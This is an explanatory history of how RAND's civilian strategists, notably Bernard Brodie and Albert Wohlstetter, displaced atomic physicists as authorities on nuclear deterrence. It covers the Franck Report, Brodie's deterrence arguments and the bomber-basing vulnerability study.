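# How RAND's Civilian Strategists Displaced Physicists as Authorities on Nuclear War

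## Who spoke about nuclear danger before RAND

Nuclear strategy is the study of how states might use nuclear weapons, threaten to use them, or keep others from using them. It took shape in the United States after 1945. At first, the people who spoke on it with authority were mostly the physicists who had built the atomic bomb. By the early 1960s, many were civilian strategists, analysts outside the armed forces who were usually trained in economics, political science or mathematics. Many of them worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that began in 1946 as an Air Force project.

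### The physicists after Hiroshima

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the bomb, had run in secret. In August 1945 its physicists could explain what a single aircraft had done to Hiroshima, and almost nobody outside the project could. Some of them had tried to warn the government before the bomb fell. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a secret report on the political consequences of the weapon. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report* that the project's scientists "do not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". They still discussed those problems for sixteen pages, explaining that they knew of a grave danger of which the rest of mankind was unaware.

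In the Franck Report of 1945, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists could promise no defence against the bomb and expected secrecy to protect the American lead for a few years at most. They also doubted that the United States could make itself safe by building enough bombs to deter any attack. A rival who feared being outgunned might be more tempted to strike suddenly, and American bombers would then have to retaliate against a country whose people and factories were widely dispersed. The committee roughly estimated that an attacker with ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy most of the industry and population in 500 square miles or more. If Americans spread out their cities until no 500 square miles held enough to cripple the country, then "the attack will not pay". The committee admitted that this would be a staggering upheaval, and much preferred an international agreement against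 a nuclear arms race. RAND later became known for this kind of reasoning, in which an attacker weighs what a strike would gain.

After the war the argument became public. In October 1945 President Truman backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have allowed military officers to run atomic energy and threatened people who shared atomic information with fines of up to $100,000 or five years in prison. Representative May allowed one day of hearings. Leo Szilard, Edward Condon and Harold Urey, all veterans of the Manhattan Project, protested, Szilard and others went to Washington to lobby, and May added a second day. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, groups as different as the Farm Bureau and the League of Women Voters took the scientists' side, and Truman withdrew his support. The Act he signed on 1 August 1946 put atomic energy under a civilian Atomic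 Energy Commission.

The scientists also built organisations to keep the subject in public view. Manhattan Project veterans founded a federation in November 1945, and it had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Our History*. *Nuclear Protest Movements* includes among the federation's allies a small committee under Albert Einstein and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, had drafted the Franck report.

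The scientists' influence had limits from the start. The 1946 Act let the president order the Commission to hand weapons to the armed forces, and international control, which many of the scientists cared about more, was never achieved. The scientists also disagreed with each other. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory that made the bomb, at first saw no pressing problem with the May–Johnson bill.

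A few years later, Oppenheimer (1953) gave the best-known description of the danger in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*. He expected that the United States and the Soviet Union would soon each be able to end the other's civilisation, and compared them to "two scorpions in a bottle", each able to kill the other only by risking its own life. He guessed that the Soviet Union was about four years behind and working at perhaps half the American scale. He took little comfort from this lead, because once each side could destroy what mattered most to the other, America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not, in any deep strategic sense, offset the Soviet two-thousandth.

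Oppenheimer wrote that each scorpion could kill the other only at the *risk* of its own life, so one that stung fast enough might survive. The strategists went on to argue mostly about whether a country could survive a nuclear war by striking fast enough, and what would stop it from trying.

Oppenheimer also complained about secrecy. He had to describe the arms race, he wrote, "without revealing anything". He gave the example of a distinguished scientist and an officer, both former leaders of the Manhattan Project, who had publicly supported doubts about the Soviet bomb. They no longer worked for the government on these matters, had not seen the evidence, and were wrong. A physicist's authority on nuclear danger rested partly on classified facts, and it weakened when he lost his clearance. Oppenheimer soon lost his own. His career as an adviser ended in 1954, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists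 (2024) recalled, after he had recommended against developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

### How RAND began

RAND's analysts did have clearances, and they had a method that had already worked in war. Operations research, or "operational research" in Britain, meant having scientists study records of military operations and suggest changes. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* describes a case from 1941, when British aircraft attacking submarines set their depth charges to explode a hundred feet down because a U-boat crew that spotted an aircraft had, on average, time to dive that far. The charges did little damage. The physicist P.M.S. Blackett, later a severe critic of the American strategists, studied the combat data with some colleagues. A U-boat at a hundred feet was out of sight, so the pilot no longer knew where to aim. Pilots could still hit boats they caught late, at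 about twenty-five feet. The command changed the setting to twenty-five feet, and the results improved so much that captured German crews suspected a new explosive.

In the Pacific, according to Bunk's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*, civilian scientists persuaded the Army Air Forces to strip the armour from B-29 bombers, and the lighter, faster aircraft came home more often. The analysts had records of many missions and could soon see whether their advice had worked, but nobody would have such records or feedback for a nuclear war.

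General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, feared that scientists would return to universities and industry when the war ended. In the autumn of 1945 he met executives of the Douglas Aircraft Company at an airfield near San Francisco and pledged ten million dollars from his leftover research budget. Hounshell (1997) recounts in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* that by March 1946 Project RAND (for "research and development") was running as a separate division of Douglas under contract to the Army Air Forces. Within two years it had more than two hundred professionals. Douglas's managers came to see it as a liability because housing the Air Force's advisers made the company look compromised when it bid for Air Force contracts. In May 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation, helped by a large interest-free loan from the Ford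 Foundation. The Air Force paid for most of its work until 1962.

The Air Force wanted "preferred methods, techniques, and instrumentalities" for air warfare. In a mid-1950s talk, a RAND speaker explained that the organisation used "preferred" as economists do, to mean whatever does a given job at the least cost or gives the most capability for a given budget. RAND could choose many of its own subjects, and its staff guarded that freedom fiercely. But its starting point was how to get the most out of an air force, whereas Franck had asked how to prevent an arms race.

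RAND gained access to secret information in stages. The Atomic Energy Commission refused to give RAND its special clearances until July 1947, when General Curtis LeMay pressured it to do so. In 1948 RAND set up a three-person physics division behind an electronic door that kept out the rest of the staff. The Air Force gave RAND wide access to its operations, intelligence and plans.

RAND brought in social scientists partly because one of its division heads, John Williams, loved game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Early in 1947 Olaf Helmer, a mathematician and logician in Williams's division, suggested that military problems were not only matters for engineers and mathematicians. Williams took up the idea because using game theory on real conflicts required finding out what nations and consumers actually valued, and mathematicians had no idea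 how to do that. That September he gathered social scientists at a conference in New York, and RAND set up divisions for economics and social science, although many of its engineers had doubts. American Heritage describes poor relations afterwards. The physicists thought designing a bomb was real science and the rest peripheral, and many of the social scientists thought the physicists arrogant and ignorant of politics.

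RAND's speaker in the mid-1950s justified this mixture by arguing that people trust an expert's intuition within the expert's own field, but a question about bombers or air defence involves technology, logistics, economics, politics and the enemy's choices all at once. Nobody is expert in all of these, so nobody's unsupported judgment about the whole deserves trust. If that is right, knowing how to build a bomb gives a physicist no special standing on how to avoid a war, and an economist has none either. The speaker claimed only that a mixed team working within an explicit framework "can perhaps do better" than the separate experts, and whether it did would have to be shown by evidence.

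Nuclear strategy was a small part of the work at RAND, which also designed satellites, studied the Soviet economy and developed new methods of computation. Hounshell warns that most histories of RAND rely on a single famous study of bomber bases, an approach he compares to describing an elephant from its tail.

### The basic terms

The bombs of 1945 worked by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. A hydrogen or thermonuclear bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light hydrogen atoms. Oppenheimer put the Hiroshima bomb at about 15,000 tons of TNT and its dead at more than 70,000. A fusion bomb could yield 20 million tons, over 1,300 times as much. Late in 1951, before anyone had tested a full hydrogen bomb, four RAND analysts began studying what such a weapon would do. Ernst Plesset, a physicist, drew circles showing the reach of blast, heat and radiation,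 and his colleagues laid them over maps. They estimated that fifty-five 20-million-ton bombs would wipe out the fifty largest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. James Lipp, the missile expert, calculated that using such bombs on a European battlefield would kill nearly two million people even under the best of circumstances. He left the project after three weeks. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952.

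**Deterrence** means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. If Soviet leaders leave West Germany alone because they believe American bombers would destroy Moscow in reply, deterrence has worked. This is hard to observe because it depends on what the other side believes, and the leaders may never have meant to invade.

A first strike opens a nuclear war. A second strike is the retaliation that a country can still deliver after absorbing a first strike, for example with bombers that survived a raid on their airfield.

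**Vulnerability** is the share of a retaliatory force that an enemy could destroy before it is used. Suppose a country keeps a hundred bombers on five airfields, twenty on each, and the enemy can hit any four airfields without warning. The attack would destroy eighty bombers, so vulnerability is 80 per cent and twenty bombers remain for a second strike. Buying another hundred bombers for the same five airfields would leave forty. Spreading the original hundred evenly over ten airfields would leave sixty, possibly at a much lower price. Deterrence depends on the surviving bombers, but according to RAND's *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996), Air Force planners paid them little attention in the early 1950s because they assumed they would get enough warning to launch first.

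The strategists use the term **strategic stability** for a situation in which neither side can gain by striking first. Oppenheimer's scorpions are stable only if neither can kill the other quickly enough to avoid being stung.

A counterforce weapon is aimed at a military target such as a Soviet bomber base, and a countercity weapon at a city such as Leningrad. Sparing cities is attractive because a country can hold them hostage, threatening to destroy them later if the enemy does not stop. But the distinction is harder to maintain in practice. When two RAND analysts tried in 1952 to plan attacks on Soviet industry that would kill as few people as possible, they still calculated that ten or eleven million civilians would die.

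### The strategists

The leading theorists in *The Science of Strategy*, a survey of deterrence and coercion theory, are Bernard Brodie, Albert Wohlstetter, Herman Kahn, Thomas Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg. Brodie, a political scientist from the University of Chicago, wrote about the atomic bomb in 1946 and was one of the four people on the hydrogen bomb study. Wohlstetter had studied mathematical logic and became known for the study of bomber bases. Schelling, an economist with a Harvard doctorate, spent about a year at RAND in the late 1950s and applied bargaining theory to war.

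The physicists and the civilian strategists were never entirely separate groups. Kahn, the clearest example, was a physicist who did weapons calculations in RAND's physics division before he became famous for writing about how a country might fight and survive a nuclear war. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and a RAND consultant from 1947, had worked on the Manhattan Project. David Griggs, the first head of RAND's physics division, testified against Oppenheimer at the 1954 hearings on Oppenheimer's loyalty. Oppenheimer and the political scientist Brodie, who knew each other, had separately come to much the same opinion by early 1952, that bombing Soviet cities with hydrogen bombs made no sense and that nuclear weapons might better be used against armies in the field. Both men thus disagreed with the Air Force, which paid Brodie's salary.

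Economists replacing physicists as lecturers does not prove that authority over nuclear questions moved. One set of physicists may have lost a quarrel with another while new people arrived beside them. If authority did move, did the new methods justify the change by revealing things about nuclear war that the physicists had not known or could not have known? And what was lost? Franck's committee had started from the need for an agreement between nations, while RAND's contract started from the preferred methods of air warfare.

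## Argument from history and logic: Brodie on deterrence

Bernard Brodie was a naval historian who wrote his doctoral dissertation at Chicago, under the economist Jacob Viner, on how naval inventions since 1814 had changed international politics. He served in the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance during the war and began teaching at Yale in 1945. That autumn Yale's Institute of International Studies published his paper "The Atomic Bomb and American Security". In *The Development of Nuclear Strategy*, Brodie called it the first analytical paper on the military implications of nuclear weapons, and recalled that the job fell to him because few other civilians were interested in military strategy.

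Brodie expanded the paper into two chapters of *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), a book he edited and wrote with Wolfers and other colleagues. General Eisenhower had a copy of the draft. In the introduction, Frederick Dunn, the institute's director, praised the physicists for waking the public up but thought them too ready to expect mechanical answers. He wrote that controlling the bomb was a political problem and belonged to experts in politics.

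Brodie thought that the generals and admirals kept appealing to military history without knowing much of it, and that some distinguished scientists were guessing in public without the discipline they used in the laboratory. Harold Urey had reportedly said that an enemy could finish the United States as a military power by checking a trunk with a bomb in it at each of twenty railway stations. Brodie answered that the bomb's mechanism was too massive for a suitcase, and that finding one bomb would warn the whole country.

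### The premises of 1946

Brodie listed eight propositions about the bomb and tried to work out from them what a future war would look like.

Brodie started by arguing that one to ten bombs could effectively destroy any city in the world. Oppenheimer had said that the Nagasaki bomb would have destroyed ten square miles if the city had been that large. New York covered 365 square miles, but ten well-placed bombs would be enough to turn it from a contributor to the economy into a disaster area that needed outside help.

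Brodie also held that no adequate defence existed or was likely to. Admiral Chester Nimitz had just told an audience in Washington that man had always devised a counter to every weapon. Brodie drew on his training to answer that the counters had only ever reduced the damage. After the First World War the British thought that depth charges and Asdic, an early form of sonar, had beaten the submarine, but a slightly improved U-boat then sank over 23 million tons of shipping. London's defence against the V-1 flying bomb counted as a success, yet 2,300 of them hit the city in eighty days. On the best day, 28 August 1944, the defenders shot down 97 of 101. Brodie remarked that if the other four had been atomic, the survivors would not have thought much of the record.

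Distance gave little protection either. A bomber normally has to return home and carry enough bombs to make the trip worthwhile, so an aircraft that could fly 6,000 miles non-stop could usefully bomb only targets less than 1,500 miles away. But one atomic bomb is enough to justify the trip, and a government might sacrifice the aircraft and crew to deliver it. In November 1945 a B-29 flew almost 8,200 miles from Guam to Washington.

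General Arnold, RAND's founder, thought that atomic bombs were too expensive to risk without command of the air. Brodie calculated that if the Manhattan Project's two billion dollars had produced twenty bombs by August 1945, each had cost a hundred million, as much as a battleship. But most of that money had gone into plants that would keep producing bombs, and Oppenheimer expected the price to fall to about a million dollars, less than that of two B-17 bombers. A country with 5,000 bombs that needed 500 hits could lose nine out of every ten, so fighters that shot down 90 per cent of the attackers would still fail to save the cities.

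By the same reasoning, numerical superiority lost most of its importance, because a country has only so many cities worth bombing. If 2,000 bombs are enough to destroy either country's economy, it matters little that one side has 6,000 and the other 2,000. Brodie made this argument in 1946, seven years before Oppenheimer made much the same point about the twenty-thousandth bomb.

Brodie's premises about the weapon were testable, and on the whole they held up. He estimated that other powers would need five to ten years to start producing bombs, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, said that the bomb would be a problem for Americans' grandchildren. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. A critic writing for the Hoover Institution objects that the book built a permanent doctrine on two flimsy cities that had taken no precautions, and that a bomb of that size may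 do little to a hardened target. The point about hardened targets is true, but Brodie's claim concerned cities, and he wanted his own side's bombs underground because hardened targets are difficult to destroy.

### From winning wars to averting them

Many people who accepted these premises concluded that the bomb favoured the aggressor. Oppenheimer had written in November 1945 that surprise and terror were as intrinsic to it as the fissionable nuclei. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that the aggressor had the advantage only if it did not have to fear retaliation, an assumption Oppenheimer had left unstated. A country that destroys another's cities on Monday and loses its own on Tuesday has gained only a day by surprise. Brodie credited this point to Viner, his old teacher.

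Brodie wrote no equations, but his argument can be expressed as an inequality. An attack is worthwhile only if *G* is greater than *p* × *L*, where *G* is the attacker's gain from a successful war, *L* is its loss from retaliation, and *p* is the chance of retaliation as the attacker judges it. If the loss of its cities would be a hundred times as great as its possible gain, any chance of retaliation above one per cent should deter it. This is why Brodie could say that the threat need not be certain, and that "the prediction is more important than the fact."

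Brodie concluded that because no victory would be worth the losses, winning wars could no longer be the purpose of armed forces. "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them," he wrote of the American military establishment, adding that it could have almost no other useful purpose.

Deterrence required a force that could retaliate after an attack, because Brodie expected the United States to be hit first. He thought its constitution made it unlikely to strike first. The retaliatory force therefore had to be kept apart from the cities, on many widely separated reservations, with its own communications and its bombs underground as far as possible. Its commander needed the authority to act alone once he was certain that atomic bombs were hitting the country, because the country's leaders might be dead. Everything else also had to be ready in advance, and Brodie called plans to mobilise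 industry after war broke out "pre-atomic thinking".

Brodie dismissed the idea of dispersing cities, the drastic remedy that Franck's committee had considered in 1945. Planners were proposing "linear" cities, one mile wide and many miles long, at an estimated cost of up to 300 billion dollars. New York would have stretched the length of Pennsylvania. If one bomb could wreck a city three miles square, three could wreck the same city rebuilt as a strip nine miles by one, and the two extra bombs would cost almost nothing compared with moving the city.

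Dunn argued that deterrence could support international control. The more completely nations disarmed, the more a cheat could gain by hiding a few bombs. If the others kept the means to retaliate, a cheat that used its bombs would be devastated in return. Inspection would still help, he thought. Advocates of world government disagreed. Zellen (2015), in *Bernard Brodie and the Bomb*, reports that they opposed the publication of Brodie's paper, and that Robert Hutchins, president of the University of Chicago, wrote a critical review of the book for the *New York Times*.

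Nobody could look up *p* or *G*, because both were judgments made by Soviet leaders. An attacker might not care about its cities as much as Brodie supposed, and he admitted that irresponsible or desperate men might again rule powerful states. He hoped that their generals, at least, would see that aggression would now bring heavy losses. The inequality also leaves out the harm a government expects if it waits. A government that expects an attack next week may strike today, even if it foresees terrible retaliation, because it believes it will suffer either way. Brodie saw this danger mainly in a war already under way, when each side's "intolerable fear" of the other's bombs might lead it to use its own first.

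Brodie saw another gap in deterrence more clearly. Fear of the bomb might protect the great powers but also encourage them to bully their neighbours. Hitler had made bloodless gains by exploiting other countries' horror of war. A ruler with atomic bombs might do the same, until a series of such gains led to the war everyone had feared. Diplomats would still have plenty of work to do, and Brodie wrote that he had no illusions about a purely military solution.

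### Borrowing from economics

Three years later, in his 1949 article "Strategy as a Science" (reprinted in Mahnken and Maiolo 2008, *Strategic Studies*), Brodie complained that the military profession relied on maxims. For example, the Canadian chiefs of staff had adopted a principle called "economy of effort", which called for a "balanced" employment of forces and an effective concentration at the "decisive" time and place. An officer who already knew which employment was balanced and which place was decisive would not need the principle.

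Brodie wanted strategists to work as economists did, refining a few obvious propositions until they could settle particular cases. He argued that both fields are about using limited resources efficiently. His main example was marginal utility, the extra benefit from one more unit of something. He proposed that a force is balanced when the last increment added to each part is worth about the same. If another hundred million dollars would put five more bombs on target when spent on bombers and eight when spent on aircraft carriers, the planner should move money from bombers to carriers. Each additional carrier adds less, so the planner stops when the same money would add the same number of bombs on target either way.

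Brodie gave examples from the recent war. Before Pearl Harbor, the Navy had fitted its battleships with just enough anti-aircraft guns to cover each quarter of the sky, and thought that was enough. More than a year after the attack, it decided to fit as many as a ship could carry. Another gun had all along been worth more than much of what was cluttering the deck. At Leyte Gulf in 1944, Admiral Halsey followed the maxim "don't divide the fleet", took ninety ships after sixteen weaker Japanese ones, and left his other tasks undone. In April 1949, the Defense Secretary cancelled a giant aircraft carrier while the Air Force and Navy were arguing about whether carriers were vulnerable. Brodie pointed out that an enemy can sink any ship. He argued that the useful question was what the carrier could do that long-range bombers could not, and at what price, and that research to answer it would cost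 less than one bomber.

These examples are persuasive because the war had already shown what guns and ships could do. Brodie knew that the next war would be different. He wrote that "balance" meant little or nothing except in relation to predictions about combat, and that nobody had any experience of the mass use of atomic bombs. An economist can observe what people buy, but a planner choosing between bombers and carriers for a nuclear war has to assume what the enemy will do, and the calculation is only as reliable as that assumption.

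Brodie's proposal caught on, but he came to regret the form it took. Mahnken and Maiolo credit the article with setting the agenda for much early nuclear strategy, including its preoccupation with game theory and systems analysis. Betts (1997), in *Should Strategic Studies Survive?*, calls the results mixed because theories of nuclear deterrence multiplied while empirical studies of war lagged.

### What the hydrogen bomb changed

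Brodie joined RAND in the early 1950s and, as one of the four analysts on its hydrogen bomb study, soon had to revise some of his premises. In 1946 he had expected bombs to stay fairly scarce for fifteen or twenty years and thought an enormous increase in their power unlikely. The second view was reasonable, because the radius a bomb destroys grows only with the cube root of its energy. A bomb with a thousand times the energy destroys ten times the radius and a hundred times the area, so it seemed more sensible to use the scarce material to make more bombs.

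In November 1952 the first American hydrogen device released the energy of over five million tons of TNT, more than 250 times the 20,000 tons of the 1945 bombs. By the cube-root rule it would wreck about forty times the area. The rule was right, but hydrogen bombs turned out to be cheap enough to make in large numbers. In *Implications of Nuclear Weapons in Total War*, Brodie (1957) reviewed a decade of predictions and judged that "only the conservative guesses" had proved hopelessly wrong. By that standard, his own guess about bomb size was wrong. Arms Control Wonk (2014), a blog on nuclear policy, acknowledges that some of his predictions were incorrect but still rates nobody more prescient.

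The hydrogen bomb strengthened Brodie's case against defence. Fission bombs had left some room for an air defence that was "meaningful (though hardly satisfactory)", because an attacker needed many of them to be sure of a decisive result. Now one bomb could destroy almost any city. A second test, in March 1954, spread dangerous radioactive debris over thousands of square miles, up to 200 miles or more downwind. Brodie counted 54 American metropolitan areas that held over 60 per cent of the country's industrial capital and 65 million people, and thought the Soviet Union a roughly comparable target. Between fifty and two hundred cities made up the war economy of either country. The experts' debate about which industries to bomb first was over, since one bomb on a city would destroy all of its industries.

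Dispersing bombers also made it harder to fight a nuclear war with any restraint. An attacker trying to destroy them would have to hit many airfields, and many airfields lay near cities, whose residents would suffer much the same whether or not they were the target. Brodie thought it pointless to speak of a counterforce strategy unless the attacker took deliberate measures to spare cities.

Brodie, a historian, was by now arguing that military history had largely stopped being a useful guide. Gunpowder had taken centuries to change warfare, and until the First World War an officer could still learn from campaigns as far back as antiquity. After the atomic bomb, he wrote, the usefulness of the rifle and the infantry division was more in doubt than that of the bomb.

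His 1959 book, *Strategy in the Missile Age*, drew on all this. He rejected preventive war, a deliberate attack on the Soviet Union before it grew stronger. He wanted missiles in hardened sites so they could survive a first strike, and argued that both countries would be safer if each had a secure second strike. He also wanted conventional forces for limited wars, because a threat to destroy Moscow is hard to believe in a minor dispute when the Soviets can reply in kind. If deterrence failed, he thought the retaliation should go to military targets, which would give Soviet leaders a chance to keep the war limited. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with what he had written two years earlier about airfields near cities.

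William Snyder and John MacIntyre, whom Zellen quotes, called the book a synthesis of the major strategic ideas since 1945, many of them from Brodie's RAND colleagues. One of those colleagues, Albert Wohlstetter, objected that deterrence is not automatic. In 1946, Brodie would have agreed that a retaliatory force needed protection, but he had not calculated how much of it would survive.

### Brodie against his colleagues

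By the early 1960s many civilian strategists, and Robert McNamara's Defense Department, wanted enough conventional troops in Europe to fight even a large Soviet attack without nuclear weapons. Supporters compared the line between conventional and nuclear weapons to a firebreak, a strip of land cleared to stop a fire from spreading. They argued that once anyone crossed that line, nobody could be sure of stopping short of general war.

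Brodie had once favoured graduated responses of this kind, but turned against them after talks with French strategists in 1960. His RAND memorandum *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* (Brodie, 1965) set out why. Surprise attack had become very unlikely, he wrote, because the United States, and presumably the Soviet Union, had hardened, hidden or made mobile its retaliatory forces. A general war would therefore have to grow out of a smaller one. Whether it did would depend on what the enemy wanted and feared, which he thought the firebreak theorists neglected. He argued that their scheme would also fail if Moscow did not believe in the firebreak too, and that it let the fighting become very violent before nuclear weapons were used, which was dangerous in itself.

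He went further, proposing that using nuclear weapons on the battlefield, or threatening to, was at least as likely to check a war as to spread it. Because people abhor nuclear weapons, he reasoned, they are less likely to fire them back automatically. As evidence, he cited Moscow's reluctance to push too hard over Berlin in 1948, 1958 and 1961, and its withdrawal of missiles from Cuba "with alacrity" in 1962.

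This is thin support for so large a claim. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of these crises, so they may show Soviet caution about threats, but they show nothing about what happens after the first explosion. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Brodie also blamed the 1961 and 1962 crises on American worry about escalation, which had given Khrushchev the wrong clues. He could then treat both Soviet boldness and Soviet retreat as support for his view, and it is hard to see what would count against it. Brodie complained that his opponents' view rested "entirely on intuition", but his own rested mostly on intuition too.

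Brodie had also changed his mind about superiority. In 1946 he argued that a threefold lead in bombs meant little. In 1965 he wrote that America's growing advantage as a conflict escalated "does and should matter", because the weaker side would be less willing to go on. The two claims may be compatible, if the first is about a war that both sides fight to the end and the second is about which side backs down before that. But if both sides know that fighting to the end would ruin them, a lead helps only if Soviet leaders think it does, and counting bombs could not show whether they thought so.

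In 1971, with the Vietnam War going badly, Brodie published "Why Were We So (Strategically) Wrong?" in *Foreign Policy*. He attributed much of the civilian analysts' error to their training, which had given most of them little history or politics. He was right to include himself in the "we," since in 1949 he had told strategists to learn from economists, though he had never told them to stop reading history.

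The analysts could have answered Brodie from his own earlier work. He had spent years showing how badly admirals and generals drew lessons from past wars, and there had never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Someone who calculates has to write down the assumptions, so a critic can change one and redo the calculation. Nobody could do that with Brodie's reading of Soviet intentions. The Air Force also could not have worked out from history and logic alone how many bombers would survive on a given set of bases.

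That is a good reply when the government has settled its aim and wants to know which weapons or bases serve it best, but a weaker one for Vietnam, where the aim itself was in doubt. Comparing the cost of two bombing plans does not show whether the government being bombed will give in.

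## Systems analysis: Wohlstetter and the vulnerability of bombers

Systems analysis compares whole military systems by what they cost and what they achieve, under stated assumptions about how the enemy will respond. RAND's analysts developed it from wartime operations research. The scientists who corrected Britain's depth charges in 1941 had taken the aircraft and the weapon as given and asked how crews could use them better. By 1950 the Air Force had to decide which bombers to build and where to base them for a war that might come five or ten years later. In that time, almost everything in the calculation could change, including Soviet bombers.

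Wohlstetter (1968), in *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design*, credited the name "systems analysis" to Edwin Paxson, a mathematician at RAND. He thought it differed from operations research mainly in degree, because the analyst had to consider more factors and look further ahead. He preferred the term "opposed-systems design" because a bomber force has to work against people who are trying to defeat it, whereas a telephone engineer plans for storms and earthquakes.

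### Paxson's bombers

Paxson led RAND's first large systems analysis, a study of how the Air Force should bomb the Soviet Union. His team finished it in the days after Americans discovered that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb. According to Hounshell, the calculations covered more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs. To rank so many, the team used a single measure of success, the most damage for the least money in a one-strike campaign. The highest-ranked option was a huge fleet of cheap, mass-produced bombers, much like those of the Second World War, carrying atomic bombs.

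An invented example shows how measuring damage per dollar can favor cheap bombers. Suppose a cheap bomber costs $1 million and has one chance in four of getting through, while a fast one costs $5 million and has three chances in four. For $100 million the Air Force can buy 100 cheap bombers and expect 25 hits, or 20 fast ones and expect 15. The cheap bombers do more damage per dollar, but they need 100 atomic bombs to do it. If the country has only 20 bombs, the cheap bombers would average 5 hits and the fast ones 15. The full cheap fleet would also lose 75 crews, against 5 for the fast one, leaving few cheap bombers to fly again if the war continued.

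The American stock of fissile material was tiny, and Paxson's team had ignored this limit. Air Force officers, nearly all of them pilots, hated the study because they wanted an aircraft that outperformed everything then flying, but the shortage of bombs was reason enough to distrust its result.

RAND's staff called this difficulty the "specification problem". Before looking for the best system, an analyst has to decide what to maximise, and whether anyone can maximise it when so much about a nuclear war is uncertain. A large study of air defence, completed in 1951, ran into the same problem. RAND then gave up on a general theory of air warfare and turned to narrower questions where a good answer might be very valuable.

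### Four distances and four base systems

In the summer of 1951, the Air Staff brought RAND the narrower question of where to base bombers, and Albert Wohlstetter took it on with Fred Hoffman, Henry Rowen and R. J. Lutz. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked them in 1952 to speed up, and they finished in 1953. Their full report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), is often known by its RAND number, R-266.

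The bombers belonged to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command that would carry out a nuclear attack. Most were B-47s, medium jet bombers that could fly to a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. The plan for 1956 called for about 1,600 of them, including a reconnaissance version. In peacetime most would stay on thirty bases in the United States, at least 3,300 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. If war broke out, they would move to about seventy bases overseas.

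Wohlstetter and his colleagues organised the problem around four distances from a base: to its targets, to the best points for entering Soviet air defences, to its source of supplies, and to the Soviet bases from which bombers could attack it. Moving a base closer to its targets generally also moves it closer to Soviet bombers.

The distance to the target mattered because extending a bomber's range was expensive. Tankers could refuel a bomber in the air, but each additional tanker added less range than the one before. A B-47 force that relied on tankers would cost three times as much at 3,600 nautical miles as at 1,750, five times as much at 4,200 and ten times as much at 5,200.

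The entry point mattered because the shortest routes from the United States all reached Russia from the north, where the Soviets could concentrate their fighters. Bombers using bases around the edge of the Soviet Union could also come from the south, at night, when few Soviet fighters could find them. This would force the Soviets to spread their defences thinly.

The distance to supplies mattered less. Running a bomber wing from an overseas base cost over 50 per cent more than running it at home, but the cost hardly grew with distance, even at 10,000 miles. An overseas base used only for landing and refueling added only about 15 per cent to the cost.

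The team combined these distances in four possible systems, each using the same B-47 and the same bases in the United States.

| System | Where the bombers operate from in wartime | How they reach their targets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas | Bases close to the Soviet Union | Short flights | Soviet bombers can easily destroy them on the ground |
| Intermediate overseas | Bases further back | Longer flights with more refuelling | Expensive, and still open to atomic attack |
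| Air-refuelled | The United States | Tankers refuel them in flight | Very high cost, and northern routes the enemy can predict |
| Ground-refuelled | The United States | Brief stops at overseas bases | A few hours on the ground within Soviet reach |

The analysts then estimated the cost of a summer campaign to destroy 80 per cent of a set of Soviet industrial targets. The campaign cost 3.2 times as much with air refuelling as with ground refuelling, and extending the bombers' range alone cost about six times as much. The air-refuelled campaign also lost more bombers, because it sent out smaller strikes to save on tankers.

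The Air Force already knew that relying on tankers would be expensive. RAND's *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* quotes Vandenberg telling senators that a bomber that had to refuel in the air two or three times would fly two or three missions a month instead of fifteen or twenty, and that the Air Force would have to be five or six times as large. That was an argument for overseas bases, but the RAND team had to work out what would happen to them in a Soviet attack.

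### The war with two sides

Paxson's study had examined how much damage American bombers could do. Wohlstetter's team assumed that the Soviets would attack SAC as it tried to carry out its mission.

The team began with the American bases. A single high-altitude mass strike with 120 Soviet atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers, but with adequate warning the loss would be under 20 per cent. Of 1,600 bombers, between 240 and 400 would survive without warning, and more than 1,280 with it. Warning would therefore save at least 880 bombers, over half the force, without the Air Force buying any new ones.

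With enough warning, crews could fly the bombers away before the bombs fell. SAC had an evacuation plan, but many of its bases were too near the edge of the radar network planned for 1956 to have time to use it. The analysts proposed adding radar, moving some wings inland, and keeping a minimum crew on hand at poorly warned bases. They also wanted SAC to evacuate automatically whenever a running statistical count of unidentified aircraft passed a set level, even if this happened two or three times a year. The evacuation plan would be separate from the plan for attacking the Soviet Union, so a false alarm would not send the bombers to war.

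Overseas bases would have little or no warning of an attack. Five-sixths of the planned bases lay within a hundred miles of the sea, and submarines might launch weapons at them from there. A single bomb with the force of 40,000 tons of TNT, less than three times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, could destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of the aircraft on most bases, even if it had only an even chance of landing within 4,000 feet of its aiming point.

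The analysts tried defending these bases with more radar, more interceptors, blast protection and wider spacing between aircraft. These defences raised the cost of each bomber by 30 per cent but lowered the cost of each *surviving* bomber by 35 per cent, which implies that they doubled the share of bombers that survived (1.30 ÷ 0.65 = 2). By the usual measure of cost per aircraft, the defences would have looked wasteful.

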